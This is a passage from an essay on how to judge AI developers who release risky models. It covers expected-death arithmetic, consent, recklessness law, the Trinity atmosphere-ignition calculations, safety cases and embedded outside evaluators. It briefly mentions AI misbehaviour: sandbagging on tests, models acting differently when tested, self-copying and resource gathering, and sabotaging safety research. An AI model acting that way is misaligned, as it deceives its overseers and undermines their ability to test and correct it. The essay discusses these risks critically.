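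The dispute matters most to lawyers who think liability requires harm. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability does require harm, merely raising someone's statistical chance of injury should be neither a tort (a civil wrong that people can sue over) nor a crime. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) challenge the rule that exposing someone to an unreasonable risk is not enough for a negligence claim, and quote several scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law. A legislature could accept that the patients have no claim and still let a regulator act, much as police can stop a drunk driver who has not yet hit anyone.

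Rowe's example of the blank shows that a penalty can still be justified even if there was never any physical danger. If a hidden defect had made A's model useless for attacking hospitals, A would be like Beth with the blank. Its executives would be just as much to blame, and fining them would deter other developers just as well, since those developers cannot count on hidden defects.

### The taxi and the bridge

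Even if only some risks wrong people, a developer still has to know how much risk is too much. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with an example in which you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. If you have forty years left to live, you would lose an average of 146 days of life to save five minutes.

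Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are also far higher, since GPT-5 could do much more good than saving five minutes but could, in the worst case, kill eight billion people instead of four. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman does not ask the people exposed to the risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

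The second difference is less one-sided than he suggests, because the benefits grow along with the harm. But the third difference seems to decide whether anyone can complain. Passengers who survive the jump have little complaint against the driver if they agreed to it, but every right to be furious if he didn't ask them.

Häggström wrote his paper the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. Humanity survived the release, but that doesn't answer his objection to the risk, just as a safe landing wouldn't answer passengers who objected to being put on a dangerous flight.

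### One in a million

No one can reduce risk to zero, and Häggström does not ask developers to. He would not object to a driving manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of killing him, which is far less than the risk of crossing a street. He thinks even the chance that crossing a street starts a chain of events ending in global catastrophe is greater than 1 in 10^30, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. So there must be some probability of extinction that a developer may accept.

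A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If he also counted the 10^16 future people that Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated could live on Earth, the figure would rise to ten billion.

Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but does not conclude that a one in a million risk is always forbidden. Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to strange results, as in Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an eternal reward is worth almost any sacrifice, and decision theorists still disagree about how to avoid such results. Häggström also thinks it is impractical to bring future generations into the argument, since the people alive today are reason enough to be careful.

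His caution seems right, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it. At $10 million a life, 8,000 expected deaths would cost $80 billion. A model worth $100 to each of a billion users would pass that test, although someone who thinks extinction is especially bad would demand a larger benefit. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected toll is 160 million deaths, or $1.6 quadrillion. That is more than ten times what the whole world produces in a year, and no plausible view about Pascal would make a chatbot worth that much.

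### Aaronson's 2 per cent

The 2 per cent figure comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02.

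People have since given the number other meanings. Häggström says it is the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would not think it right to halt AI development, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Others thought Aaronson was estimating how dangerous AI is. In a post the following month, Aaronson explained that he hadn't been, but then gave an estimate that happened to be the same. He thought there was about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and about the same chance or higher that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured carrying on "with extreme caution".

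In its original form, the Faust parameter is the risk a person would accept in return for a single, extraordinary benefit. Aaronson imagined accepting a 2 per cent risk in return for a theory of quantum gravity and an explanation of consciousness. His willingness to do so does not support taking a 2 per cent risk for a better coding assistant, or show that anyone else should have to take the risk with him.

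Häggström does not name his own figure, but says it is far above 1 in 10^30 and far below the current risk, which he thinks is well into double digits. He reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of a disastrous outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. Both estimates are opinions about where the technology is heading, so neither can be attached to a particular release. But Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, instead of leaving everyone else to show that it is large.

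### Thirty-five releases

Someone who accepts a 2 per cent risk of human extinction from GPT-5 also has to consider applying the same rule to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström warns that after a few dozen such releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the probability of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, which falls to 49 per cent at the thirty-fifth release. Five companies could reach that total by releasing seven models each, although each company would have taken a risk of only about 13 per cent in total and no more than 2 per cent with any one release.

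To keep the total risk below 2 per cent over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. More releases would require a lower limit. A limit on each release therefore does little to control the total risk unless somebody also counts the releases.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose they all depend on whether one widely used safety method works, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it has a fatal flaw that the first release would expose. Then the first release carries nearly all the risk and the next 34 add hardly any. Later releases could also be more dangerous than the first, because the models are more capable. The figure of 35 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast.

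Because small risks add up, Hansson's approach is more attractive than a threshold. He asks whether a system of risk-taking is fair and works to people's advantage, so his question covers all 35 releases together. A patient might gain if one company takes one small risk to cure a disease, but she is much less likely to gain if every company takes the same risk several times a year.

### Can eight billion people consent?

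Häggström has doubts about the intuitive idea that Altman may not risk your life without your informed consent, because the idea comes from medicine, where a doctor can ask one patient about one operation. A developer would need to ask everyone. If any one person could veto a release, nothing would be released, and the same rule would prevent anyone from building power stations or airports. If the majority could overrule her, she would have no way to opt out, and Hansson thinks calling this informed consent is misleading. Häggström says geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is perhaps the closest comparison, since it would also affect nearly everyone on the planet.

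He still thinks developers need collective consent, which would require elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. No such election has happened. He adds that developers would need consent even if nobody died, because they expect their products to transform work and much of the rest of society.

Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car. Nobody held a referendum on any of them, and people today are mostly glad that nobody did. The comparison is fair for the social upheaval that AI may cause, since cars also caused upheaval. It is weaker for extinction, because governments could introduce speed limits and seat belts after cars turned out to kill people, but nobody would be left to protect after extinction.

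An election would not solve the whole problem, because well over nine-tenths of the people an American developer puts at risk cannot vote in the United States, and neither can American children. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, asks developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get in the circumstances, and at least to involve people who have no money or power at stake. That falls well short of consent, but it would leave A's executives with fewer excuses than if they had made the decision among themselves.

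### "Think of the lives it will save"

Developers can point out that caution also kills people. Aaronson gives the example of activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were confident that they were saving the world, but in his view they forced it to burn more fossil fuels. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and an AI far more capable than any human might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

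His simplest model compares building such a superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a healthy 20-year-old's death rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

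The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula gives a limit of about 33 per cent. Most people would find even that horrifying. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this. Their results favour somewhat more caution but still often support accepting large risks.

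A developer could also find support in more conventional calculations. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. But it also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, which is a reason not to let developers decide for everyone.

The comparison with surgery leaves out who chooses the risk. Bostrom's patient weighs a danger to his own life, whereas a developer is more like a surgeon who operates on eight billion people without their consent and is paid for it. *Risk Ethics* makes a similar criticism of utilitarian theories in general, which draw no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself and imposing it on someone else for the same purpose. Bostrom observes that people's interests conflict. Someone who is 85 and ill has little to lose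 and might reasonably want superintelligence at once, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait until it is safer. He argues that society may owe extra weight to the sick and the poor, who gain most from hurrying. That is a serious argument for considering their interests, but a government or an international body would be a better judge of it than a company with a product to sell.

The more important reply is that developers usually have to choose between releasing a model now and releasing it a bit later, and rarely between now and never. Suppose, very generously, that a model would stop all deaths on release but carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction, and that six more months of safety work would halve that risk. About 31 million people would die during the delay, but cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Waiting is clearly better, even if only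 people alive today count. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. An ordinary new model will not end death, so delaying it does much less harm and the case for waiting is stronger.

Bostrom would agree with much of this. In many of his models, the best policy is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers would learn most about its safety once they could study the real system. In one of his models, it is best never to launch if the danger is very high and safety work is making no progress. He considers only the interests of existing people, and in a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online he warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best. The paper is therefore a good argument against the view that a 2 per cent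 risk could never be justified, but it is a poor defence for A, because A would have to show that its own release brought benefits that waiting would have lost.

Saunders thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, reviewed by independent people. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides would not be enough, since a small error in the estimates could reverse the result. He suggests that ten times might be. Companies would complain that almost nothing could meet this standard, but the margin seems reasonable when the estimates come from the company that stands to gain.

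### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The other common defence is that refusing to build a dangerous model achieves nothing, because a less careful rival will build it anyway. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, since work might move underground, to less scrupulous developers, or to less cooperative countries. A company that really is safer than its competitors may then do more good by staying ahead.

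The taxi driver could similarly argue that if he refuses to jump the bridge, another driver will force the passengers into her cab and jump with a 5 per cent chance of a crash. If that were true, the passengers might well want him to jump, and he would not wrong them by jumping. But they would expect him to be very sure about the other driver, and they would want to know whether he had tried to stop her.

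For a developer, the defence works only if its release stops the rival's. Suppose developer A's release would carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and the rival's 5 per cent. If A's release replaces the rival's, the total risk falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. If the rival releases its model regardless, the total rises to about 6.9 per cent. A's release therefore lowers the total risk only if it has more than about a 39 per cent chance of stopping the rival's. In practice, a release often has the opposite effect, because it shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry.

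Häggström gives another reason for suspicion. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. He thinks this belief helps explain why they race, but insists that it doesn't excuse them. If everyone reasons this way, they all take risks that each would have preferred everyone to avoid, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

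Saunders takes the rival defence more seriously, and sets conditions for any company that relies on it. The company should write down in advance what would make it stop racing, such as a large enough lead. It should check how close its competitors really are, since it may be "racing its own shadow", and a rival that copies its work may never overtake it. It should compare the harm of losing with the risks of racing. It should also seriously try alternatives, including negotiation, even if it expects them to fail. He has in mind the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany would not get one, but most of his colleagues stayed.

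Saunders says he saw no serious effort at OpenAI to meet these conditions, though he later gave the company partial credit for one abandoned attempt at an alternative to racing. He is a critic who resigned, and the company might give a different account. His conditions are still useful because a developer whose defence was sincere could meet them. If A had written down when it would stop, found good evidence that a rival was weeks away from a more dangerous release, and asked that rival to wait, it could give the patients a justification they might accept. If A had merely assumed that someone else would do the same thing, its excuse would be no better than Beth's if she told Adam that the park was full of people with guns.

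## How can outsiders tell whether a developer was reckless?

The best practical argument for judging developers by outcomes is that outsiders can't directly observe how large a risk a developer took. When developer B's model shuts down hospitals, reporters can count the dead and engineers can trace the attack. Developer A's release is followed by a year without harm, so a patient who wants to know whether A wronged her has only what A chose to write down. If critics accuse A of taking a 2 per cent risk, A can reply that the true figure was one in a billion, and they may have no way to prove otherwise.

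Even after the attacks, a court has to estimate the risk as it stood before the release to decide whether B was reckless or merely unlucky. Courts often make such estimates for drivers and surgeons with the help of accident statistics and long experience, but they have neither for a new kind of AI model.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, in the text reproduced by UMKC School of Law, sets a test of recklessness with four elements:

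1. The defendant was conscious of the risk and disregarded it.
2. The risk was substantial.
3. The risk was unjustifiable.
4. Disregarding it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation.

Awareness is the element a careless company can most easily avoid. If A's chief executive wrote in an email that the model might kill hospital patients, he was clearly aware of the danger. The case is harder if he never opened the test report. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. The executive therefore could not safely ignore a report he suspected was alarming, but if he had persuaded himself that testers always exaggerate, he might be only negligent. The Code also treats a corporation as a person where relevant, so a prosecutor who charged the company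 would have to show whose awareness counted as the company's.

The Code gives no percentage for a substantial risk, and the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary says that nobody could define such risks precisely. But the Code does refer to the "nature and degree" of the risk, which suggests that the severity of the harm matters as well as its probability. A 2 per cent chance of killing patients is surely substantial, even though the same chance of scratching a parked car is trivial.

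A would try to justify the risk by pointing to the benefits of its model, and the prosecutor would look for precautions that A had skipped. The court would have to consider how large the risk was, because benefits that justify a one in a million chance of disaster may not justify a 2 per cent chance.

Jurors can easily recognise a gross deviation in a driver because they know how law-abiding people drive, but few know how a law-abiding person would release an AI model. If they could compare a developer only with other developers, they could acquit every developer in an industry where all were reckless.

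Civil courts, which apply a lower standard of negligence than the Code's "gross deviation", have faced this problem before. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. By the same reasoning, A could not defend itself by saying that no other developer tests for attacks on hospitals. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could also use voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, to decide what is reasonable.

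### A $500 million delay

Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later turned this comparison into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Many precautions only reduce the chance of an accident, and for these P is the size of the reduction.

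Suppose a developer could delay a release for more safety work at a cost of $500 million, and the possible loss is human extinction, again valued at $80 quadrillion.

| Delay cuts the chance of extinction by | Value of the delay | Negligent not to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 160 million | $500 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | No |

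The verdict therefore depends on whether the delay would have cut the risk by more than one in 160 million, and nobody can measure that. By the statistical rule of three, a developer would need about 480 million independent trials without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that a risk was below that level. Two honest experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

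The formula is easier to apply to smaller disasters. Suppose an attack on hospitals would do $10 billion of damage. A delay costing $500 million would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of an attack by at least 5 percentage points, and the whole risk B took was 2 per cent. On these figures B was not negligent in refusing to delay. But B would have been negligent to leave out a $15 million safeguard that halved the risk, because the safeguard would have prevented $100 million of expected harm.

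A critic can make almost any release look negligent by alleging a tiny risk of extinction. The philosopher Huw Price considers this objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) and replies that it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, a delay that removed a thousandth of that danger would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. That would be worth $8 trillion, provided the delay didn't just let a more dangerous rival take the lead. Price adds that people often have to act on imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice with risks.

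### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to make such a choice before the Trinity test. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was horrified. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk.

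The physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The fire would go out if it always lost energy faster. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled in 1991 that his colleague Emil Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The test went ahead in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

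Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report dated August 1946. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was more reactive than it probably is, and still found that energy losses exceeded the gains, though the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures that only bombs far larger than those then planned could produce. They also admitted a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

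Häggström compares the ending of the physicists' 1946 report to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded there that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources but that further research was needed, and released it anyway. The comparison is a good one, but Häggström describes the physicists as going ahead with their test despite the 1946 report, when they wrote it thirteen months after the test. Their earlier calculations were probably similar, and a remark by Teller is better evidence that they had been uncertain. In October 1945 he told Fermi that the danger had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

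The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. It is unclear where this figure came from, since showing that energy losses exceed gains does not produce a probability. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the 8,000 that troubled Häggström.

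The physicists were right. In 1979 two scientists at another American weapons laboratory calculated that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans as they are. Even if the oceans held twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons. So it was physically impossible for the test to ignite either one, but whether the physicists were careful enough depends on what they knew in July 1945.

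They seem to have calculated the danger carefully but been less careful about having the work checked. Admirably, they took a strange idea seriously, gave it to a specialist and, at least in the later report, deliberately overstated the danger. But secrecy kept them from asking physicists who had no stake in the bomb to check the work. Compton had also compared the danger with a Nazi victory, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people every week, though, so a long delay could also have led to more deaths.

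### When the calculation is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound (not developer A):

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

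A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Los Alamos itself made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954, when its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

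Compton's limit looks very demanding under this formula. If there was a one in 1,000 chance that the Trinity calculation was flawed, and a one in 100 chance of ignition if it was, the risk from flaws alone was ten in a million, more than three times his limit. These figures are only illustrative, but no calculation about nitrogen could have ruled them out.

If the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the estimate can rise much further than it can fall. An estimate in the middle of the range could just as easily be too high as too low. If the original estimate is 10 per cent, correcting for a possible flaw hardly matters. Ord and colleagues' argument is therefore mainly a problem for developers who claim that their risks are tiny.

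It also changes whether the $500 million delay is worthwhile. Suppose a developer's safety report estimates the risk of extinction at one in a billion, but the chance that the report is flawed raises the estimate to one in a million. If the developer used the delay to have outsiders check the report, and this halved the risk, the delay would be worth $40 billion.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations in a risk assessment, looking for separate arguments that reach the same conclusion, and having a team of critics challenge the team that wrote the assessment. They also suggest checking whether the method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. An outsider doesn't need to know the true risk to find out whether a developer did these things.

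### Judging the people who made the estimate

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, proposes that when judges cannot assess a risk directly, they look at how experts reached their conclusion about it. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a machine for smashing particles together at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

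In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that CERN's collider could under certain assumptions. A CERN group then argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work. A 2008 paper gave several separate arguments for safety, as Ord and colleagues would recommend. But all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

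Johnson would have a court ask whether the assessors' careers depended on the answer, how their colleagues treated dissent, and whether they said the same things in other settings. He would also trust a simple argument more than a complicated one, because each extra step leaves more room for bias. He accepts that none of this shows the collider was dangerous. A biased expert can still be right, so Johnson's questions are better for detecting a weak assurance than a large risk.

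According to Johnson, CERN told its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero, whereas people at AI companies often say it is high.

### What executives say about the risk

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the company, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he would not name a figure, saying that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll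 of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments do.

Amodei has a good reason not to give a single risk estimate for the whole future of AI, but that reason is weaker for a particular release, because by then the developer has already made most of the important choices.

Statements like these are good evidence that a developer was aware of the risk, which is usually the hardest element of recklessness to prove. Amodei has written that building AI too fast is "reckless", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. But such statements are poor evidence of how large the risk is. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10 per cent sounds scientific but isn't backed by data. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, partly agrees. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn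 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

If courts treated every frank estimate of risk as an admission of recklessness, executives would stop giving them. Coxon says some already sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Executives can also avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He had no obvious reason to be evasive, but a company's lawyers might like the phrase because it could mean 1 per cent or 30 per cent. Exaggerating the risk can also help a company, because it makes the product sound impressive to investors.

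A developer that worried about a model's risks before releasing it should not look more reckless than one that released the same model without worrying. To prevent this, a regulator could require every developer to record a risk estimate, with reasons, before each release. Developers would then gain nothing by keeping quiet about their concerns, and any developer with an absurdly low estimate would have to defend it.

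### Ignored warnings and broken promises

Warnings from a developer's own staff are often better evidence than its executives' interviews, because they tend to be about a particular danger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Price points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. They had damaged seals from earlier flights and understood how the seals worked, which was enough for the warning to deserve a proper answer.

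An unanswered warning is damning only if it was specific and credible and reached someone who could act on it. Large companies receive many warnings, and hindsight makes the correct one stand out. The most useful evidence is what the developer did after the warning. If A's managers ran another test and found that the tester was mistaken, they behaved well, even if an attack happened later for a different reason.

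A lack of written warnings is weak evidence that a developer was careful if the company kept people from writing them down or employees were afraid to speak up. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let serious safety problems persist while companies formally complied with the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

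Developers also publish policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. According to Häggström, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated models from low to critical in four areas, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Whether OpenAI could release a model depended on its highest rating in any area. If a developer breaks such a rule, outsiders can judge it by a standard it chose, probably when it was under less pressure to release something.

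A developer judged against its own safety policy can avoid blame by writing a weak policy, or by changing a strong one shortly before it would apply. A developer can also follow its policy exactly and still miss the danger. Häggström notes that a later version of OpenAI's framework did not yet test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test to hide what it can do. Outsiders should therefore compare developers' policies with one another, as well as comparing each developer's conduct with its policy. Otherwise, a company that promised nothing would look better than one that kept most of its many promises.

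### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and other dangerous installations, and AI developers have begun to write them. A typical case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our safety research", and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, agreed in November 2026 to assess four claims of this kind at OpenAI:

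- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
- It has not tried to do so while in use inside the company.
- If it planned to, its reasoning would give it away.

This layout helps an outsider find the weak points. Someone who accepts the first three claims can still ask how anyone knows the fourth is true. A safety case also records what the developer believed and why, which makes it harder for the developer to invent a better justification after an accident.

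The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They missed dangers that a real search might have found.

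Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover everything users will try with an AI model, and that a model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. The chance of a hidden flaw in a safety case that relies mainly on test results may therefore be much higher than the one in 1,000 in Ord and colleagues' example.

In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. Anthropic published one in August 2026. These reports give outsiders a dated record of what the company said it knew, but the company chooses what to include and can leave out objections it could not answer or tests it never ran.

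### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can learn more if a developer gives them inside access. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. By mid-October six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, had offices and computers at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

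Evaluators like these could notice a warning that managers had ignored or a test that the company had left out of its report. They could do so before anyone was hurt, even at a company whose releases had all gone well.

Their access has limits that a careless company could exploit. METR may not see legally privileged information, so a developer could hide its most candid assessments by having its lawyers commission them. Six people also cannot read everything. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and warns that they will spend most of their time just keeping up.

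Companies also choose who examines them, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published a letter arguing against such ties. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, but it planned for nonprofits to use their own money.

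OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for instance, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

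### Is a careful procedure enough?

All this evidence shows how a developer behaved, and only indirectly how likely a disaster was. That is enough for some purposes, such as comparing developers. If one developer answered its testers' warnings, stated its limits in advance and paid independent critics to attack its safety case, while another did none of these things with a similar model, the second was more careless, whether the risk of disaster was 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent.

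Checking a developer's procedures does not entirely remove the need to estimate risk, because how much care a developer should take depends on how dangerous its product might be. A spam filter, for example, does not need a safety case. A judge needs at least a rough idea of the risk before deciding that omitting a test was reckless, but a range such as "between 0.1 and 10 per cent" may be enough. If even the bottom of the range would justify the precaution, the judge does not need a more exact figure. For instance, a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction would easily justify a $500 million delay that halved it.

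Judging a developer is harder when estimates of the risk range from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. If the burden of proof is on developers, as Häggström argues, the developer would have to wait. Critics could reply that nobody can prove that anything is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection about dropping a pencil by pointing out that nobody has a plausible account of how that would destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to. But if a developer's own safety staff can describe how its model might cause a catastrophe, it seems fair to ask the developer for an answer that independent experts find convincing. If those experts remain divided after a serious review, the developer has done more than most but has not shown that the release is safe.

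Following a flawless procedure also does not excuse taking too large a risk. Suppose C had written a thorough safety case, invited evaluators in, and recorded their shared conclusion that its model had a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If C released the model anyway, those records would be the best evidence that it was reckless.

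## Should near misses be punished?

Near misses can show how dangerous a release was before anyone dies. Suppose again that a technician cuts off a gang using A's model forty seconds before a hospital's ventilators would have stopped. No patient dies, and investigators have the model, the logs and the gang's methods. They could use this evidence only to help A and its rivals repair their safeguards, or also to fine A for releasing the model. The law has long punished dangerous conduct even when nobody was hurt. The harder question is whether A would report its next near miss if it expected a fine.

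### Crimes without a victim

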